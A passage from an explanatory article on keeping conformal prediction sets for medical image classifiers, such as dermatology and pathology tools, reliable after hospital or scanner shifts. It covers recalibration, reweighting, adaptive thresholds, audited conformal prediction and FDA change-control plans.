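$$\hat{c} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\hat{c}_g$$

where $N_g$ is the number of patients in group $g$ and $\hat{c}_g$ is the coverage measured in its sample. The weights matter. If the hospital confirmed 50 cases from each group and took a plain average, it would expect to measure 90%, exactly on target, although true coverage is 87%. Most of the confirmations should go to the one-label sets. With 90 from that group and 10 from the other, the standard error is about 3.3 points, against 4.1 for an even split.

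Doctors can't remove harmless-looking moles just to audit software. They could follow these patients for a year, or ask several dermatologists to diagnose the moles without seeing the prediction sets. Otherwise, a doctor might see {nevus} and record "nevus" without a biopsy, and the audit would count the set as correct even if it missed the true diagnosis.

A detector that rejects unfamiliar images similarly limits what the figures mean. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) calibrates on the cases that such a detector accepts, so its coverage guarantee applies only to those cases. A hospital should report the share of rejected images alongside coverage, because a tool could reach 90% coverage by rejecting most of its patients' images.

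### Recalibrating and reweighting

Local recalibration is the simplest repair. The hospital gathers new confirmed cases and recomputes the threshold, assuming that future patients will resemble them. This works for changes in both images and disease frequency, but each site needs several hundred confirmed diagnoses and must repeat the process after the next change.

Recalibration also does not change the classifier. In Boston, the five classifiers ranked patients little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58. A doctor would therefore learn little more from sets recalibrated to 90% coverage than from sets built from random scores.

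When only the disease frequencies have changed, reweighting can save labels. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest that a hospital that knows its frequencies from past records should resample or weight the calibration set to match them. Each calibration case with disease $y$ gets the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{\text{share of } y \text{ in the new hospital}}{\text{share of } y \text{ in the calibration set}}$$

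A label $y$ then enters the set if its score is no higher than the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \le t} w(Y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(Y_i) + w(y)} \ge 1-\alpha$$

When all the weights equal one, this is the ordinary threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the weighted version has coverage of at least 1 − α if the weights are correct and each disease looks the same as before.

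In the clinic where melanoma rose from 5% to 30% of patients, each melanoma in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each other lesion gets 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. The 50 melanomas in a calibration set of 1,000 then carry 30% of the weight, so the 1,000 cases are only about as informative as 430 unweighted ones. Weighting returns overall coverage to 90%, but coverage for melanoma can still be lower. If the sets contained the right label for 98% of the other lesions, they would need to contain it for only 71% of melanomas to reach the target.

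Few hospitals know their new class frequencies exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), found that known weights brought coverage close to its target and that estimated weights did slightly worse. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* computes a range for each weight, so its guarantee allows for estimation errors.

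The usual way to estimate the frequencies needs no new diagnoses. Suppose the classifier's first choice is melanoma for 80% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions, and it is melanoma for 24% of the new images. If $\pi$ is the new share of melanomas, then

$$0.80\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi) = 0.24$$

which gives a $\pi$ of 20%. But suppose the share is still 5%, and a new camera makes the classifier mistake 21% of harmless lesions for melanoma. It would then choose melanoma for 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 21%, or again 24%, of the images. The hospital would conclude that melanoma had become four times as common when the fault was in the camera.

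*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if images and disease frequencies may both change freely, no rule can recover the right threshold for every disease without labels from the new setting. A hospital that wants to do without confirmed diagnoses therefore has to assume something about what changed.

Weighting by image is the counterpart for changes in the images. Each calibration case gets the weight

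$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

the ratio of how likely such an image is in the new setting and in the old one. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* recommends this for gradual scanner drift. The method assumes that an image of a given appearance means the same diagnosis in both places, and that the old data contain images like the new ones. A new scanner can violate both assumptions. If its images look unlike any in the calibration set, no old case can stand in for them, whatever its weight. The ratio is also hard to estimate for images with thousands of pixels.

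Another option is to treat the classifier's own answers on new images as if they were diagnoses. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) does this but replaces some answers with random labels when the classifier is unsure. On handwritten digits and small everyday photographs, this method reduced the loss of coverage and made the sets larger. The method seems risky for medicine because a confident error would enter the calibration set as a correct diagnosis.

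### Thresholds that adapt case by case

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that adjusts the error rate after every confirmed case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. With an α of 0.10 and a γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the working error rate by 0.009, so later sets get larger. Each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the working error rate settles at a level where about one set in ten misses.

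The method makes no assumption about how the data change. But it guarantees only the long-run average share of misses, and with these settings the guarantee still allows that share to be about 9 percentage points off target after 1,000 confirmed cases. The method can also reach the average in unhelpful ways, such as giving long sets one month to make up for too many misses the month before. Lee found that it restored coverage after a severe shift but made the sets substantially less informative.

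Late diagnoses are the main obstacle to using the method in a hospital. At the coverage seen in Boston, the working error rate would fall from 0.10 to zero after about 15 patients had confirmed diagnoses, and every set would then contain every label. But if 400 patients pass through before the first diagnosis arrives, the method can't adjust any of their sets.

### Audited conformal prediction

Recalibration can restore the average while the sets still fail for the images the classifier handles worst. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, address this by training a second, smaller model to predict where the first one fails. The procedure has four steps:

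1. Collect a small batch of labelled cases from the new setting and split it in two.
2. On the first part, record whether the old classifier's first choice was right, and train an *audit model* to predict this. Its inputs can include the image, the classifier's probabilities and the distance from the old training data.
3. For a task with two labels, replace the classifier's probability for its first choice with the audit model's estimate $\hat{r}(x)$ that this choice is right. The other label gets $1-\hat{r}(x)$.
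4. Calibrate on the second part in the usual way.

Image C shows a melanoma, but the classifier labels it a nevus with a probability of 0.97. If the audit model estimates that such answers are right only 60% of the time with the new camera, the probabilities, ignoring keratosis, become 0.60 for nevus and 0.40 for melanoma. A threshold of at least 0.20 then puts both labels in the prediction set, {nevus, melanoma}.

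A second version keeps the old probabilities but varies the threshold with the audit model's estimate. Its target is 90% coverage both above and below each of five reliability levels, from 0.5 to 0.9.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on tissue patches from Camelyon17. They trained the old classifier at one hospital, then drew 90% of the new cases from that hospital and 10% from another. To judge the results, they estimated the classifier's reliability on each test patch from its accuracy on the 50 most similar patches in a separate labelled batch. The table shows results with 500 labelled patches. In the least reliable group, the old classifier was right about 17% of the time.

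| Method | Coverage, all patches | Average size, all patches | Coverage, least reliable | Average size, least reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recalibration | 90.1% | 1.04 | 19.7% | 1.10 |
| Audited, new probabilities | 90.1% | 1.05 | 78.8% | 1.49 |
| Audited, varying threshold | 90.9% | 1.09 | 83.7% | 1.82 |
| Retrained classifier | 90.1% | 1.25 | 88.8% | 1.36 |

The first row shows a risk of recalibration. Overall coverage was on target, yet about four in five sets in the least reliable group missed the true label, and nearly all of those sets had one label. The published averages imply that this group made up at most about 3% of the patches, so its misses had little effect on overall coverage.

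With the audit model, set size became a useful warning of which patches a pathologist should check, but it did not improve the diagnosis. The varying threshold gave an average of 1.82 labels to the patches that the classifier usually got wrong, compared with 1.09 to patches in general. At least 82% of the sets for those unreliable patches contained both labels, which amounts to a referral, and nearly all the rest missed the true label.

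Retraining raised coverage and shortened the sets for the least reliable patches. But at least a quarter of all patches got both labels, because 500 cases were too few to train a good classifier. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider the retrained sets too cautious. With 2,000 labelled patches, the first audited version had 89.7% coverage in the least reliable group and averaged 1.03 labels per patch overall, compared with 91.1% and 1.13 for retraining.

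The method needs labels from the new setting, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train when there are very few. The guarantee also covers only patients who resemble those in the new labelled batch, so the hospital needs another audit the next time it changes scanners. The results may overstate how well the method works, because Camelyon17 has only 50 annotated slides, and 500 patches can come from very few patients.

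### Changing the threshold of an authorised device

Each of these repairs changes the software's output for the same image. A hospital using an authorised medical device therefore has to ask whether a new threshold makes it a different device.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers settle this in advance with a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that changes must be made exactly as the plan prescribes. Any other change needs a new submission.

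The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance divides a plan into three parts. For a tool with prediction sets, a manufacturer might fill them in like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content for a local threshold |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Recompute the threshold at each hospital, with the same error rate and the same list of diagnoses |
| Modification protocol | How many confirmed local cases to collect, how to sample them, what coverage a separate test must show, and how to inform staff |
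| Impact assessment | The risk of missed melanomas if the local cases are unrepresentative, the extra work if sets grow, and how to limit both |

If an authorised plan contains such a procedure, recalibrating at one hospital is a permitted change. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to work out whether the new threshold requires a submission, and a hospital shouldn't change the threshold on its own. Choosing a different error rate is a bigger change than recomputing the threshold for the same rate, because it affects how often the tool is allowed to miss a diagnosis. Case-by-case adaptation would be the hardest to describe in a plan, since nobody can list the thresholds in advance, but the plan could at least set limits that the threshold may not cross without a human decision.

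The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law. An American plan does not authorise the same change in Europe, which has its own legal requirements.

A second document covers monitoring after sale. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the FDA published a 67-page draft in January 2025 on managing AI devices over their whole life. In February 2026, the final version was on the B-list of the FDA's planned guidance.

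A manufacturer's label reading "Contains the correct diagnosis 90% of the time" would mislead a doctor at a hospital where nobody has checked that figure, and it would not show the coverage for melanoma. On an honest label, the manufacturer would give the coverage measured in a named group of patients, with the number of cases, the dates and the scanners. It would also list coverage for each dangerous disease and for sets with only one diagnosis, and state that the figures apply at a new hospital only after a local check.
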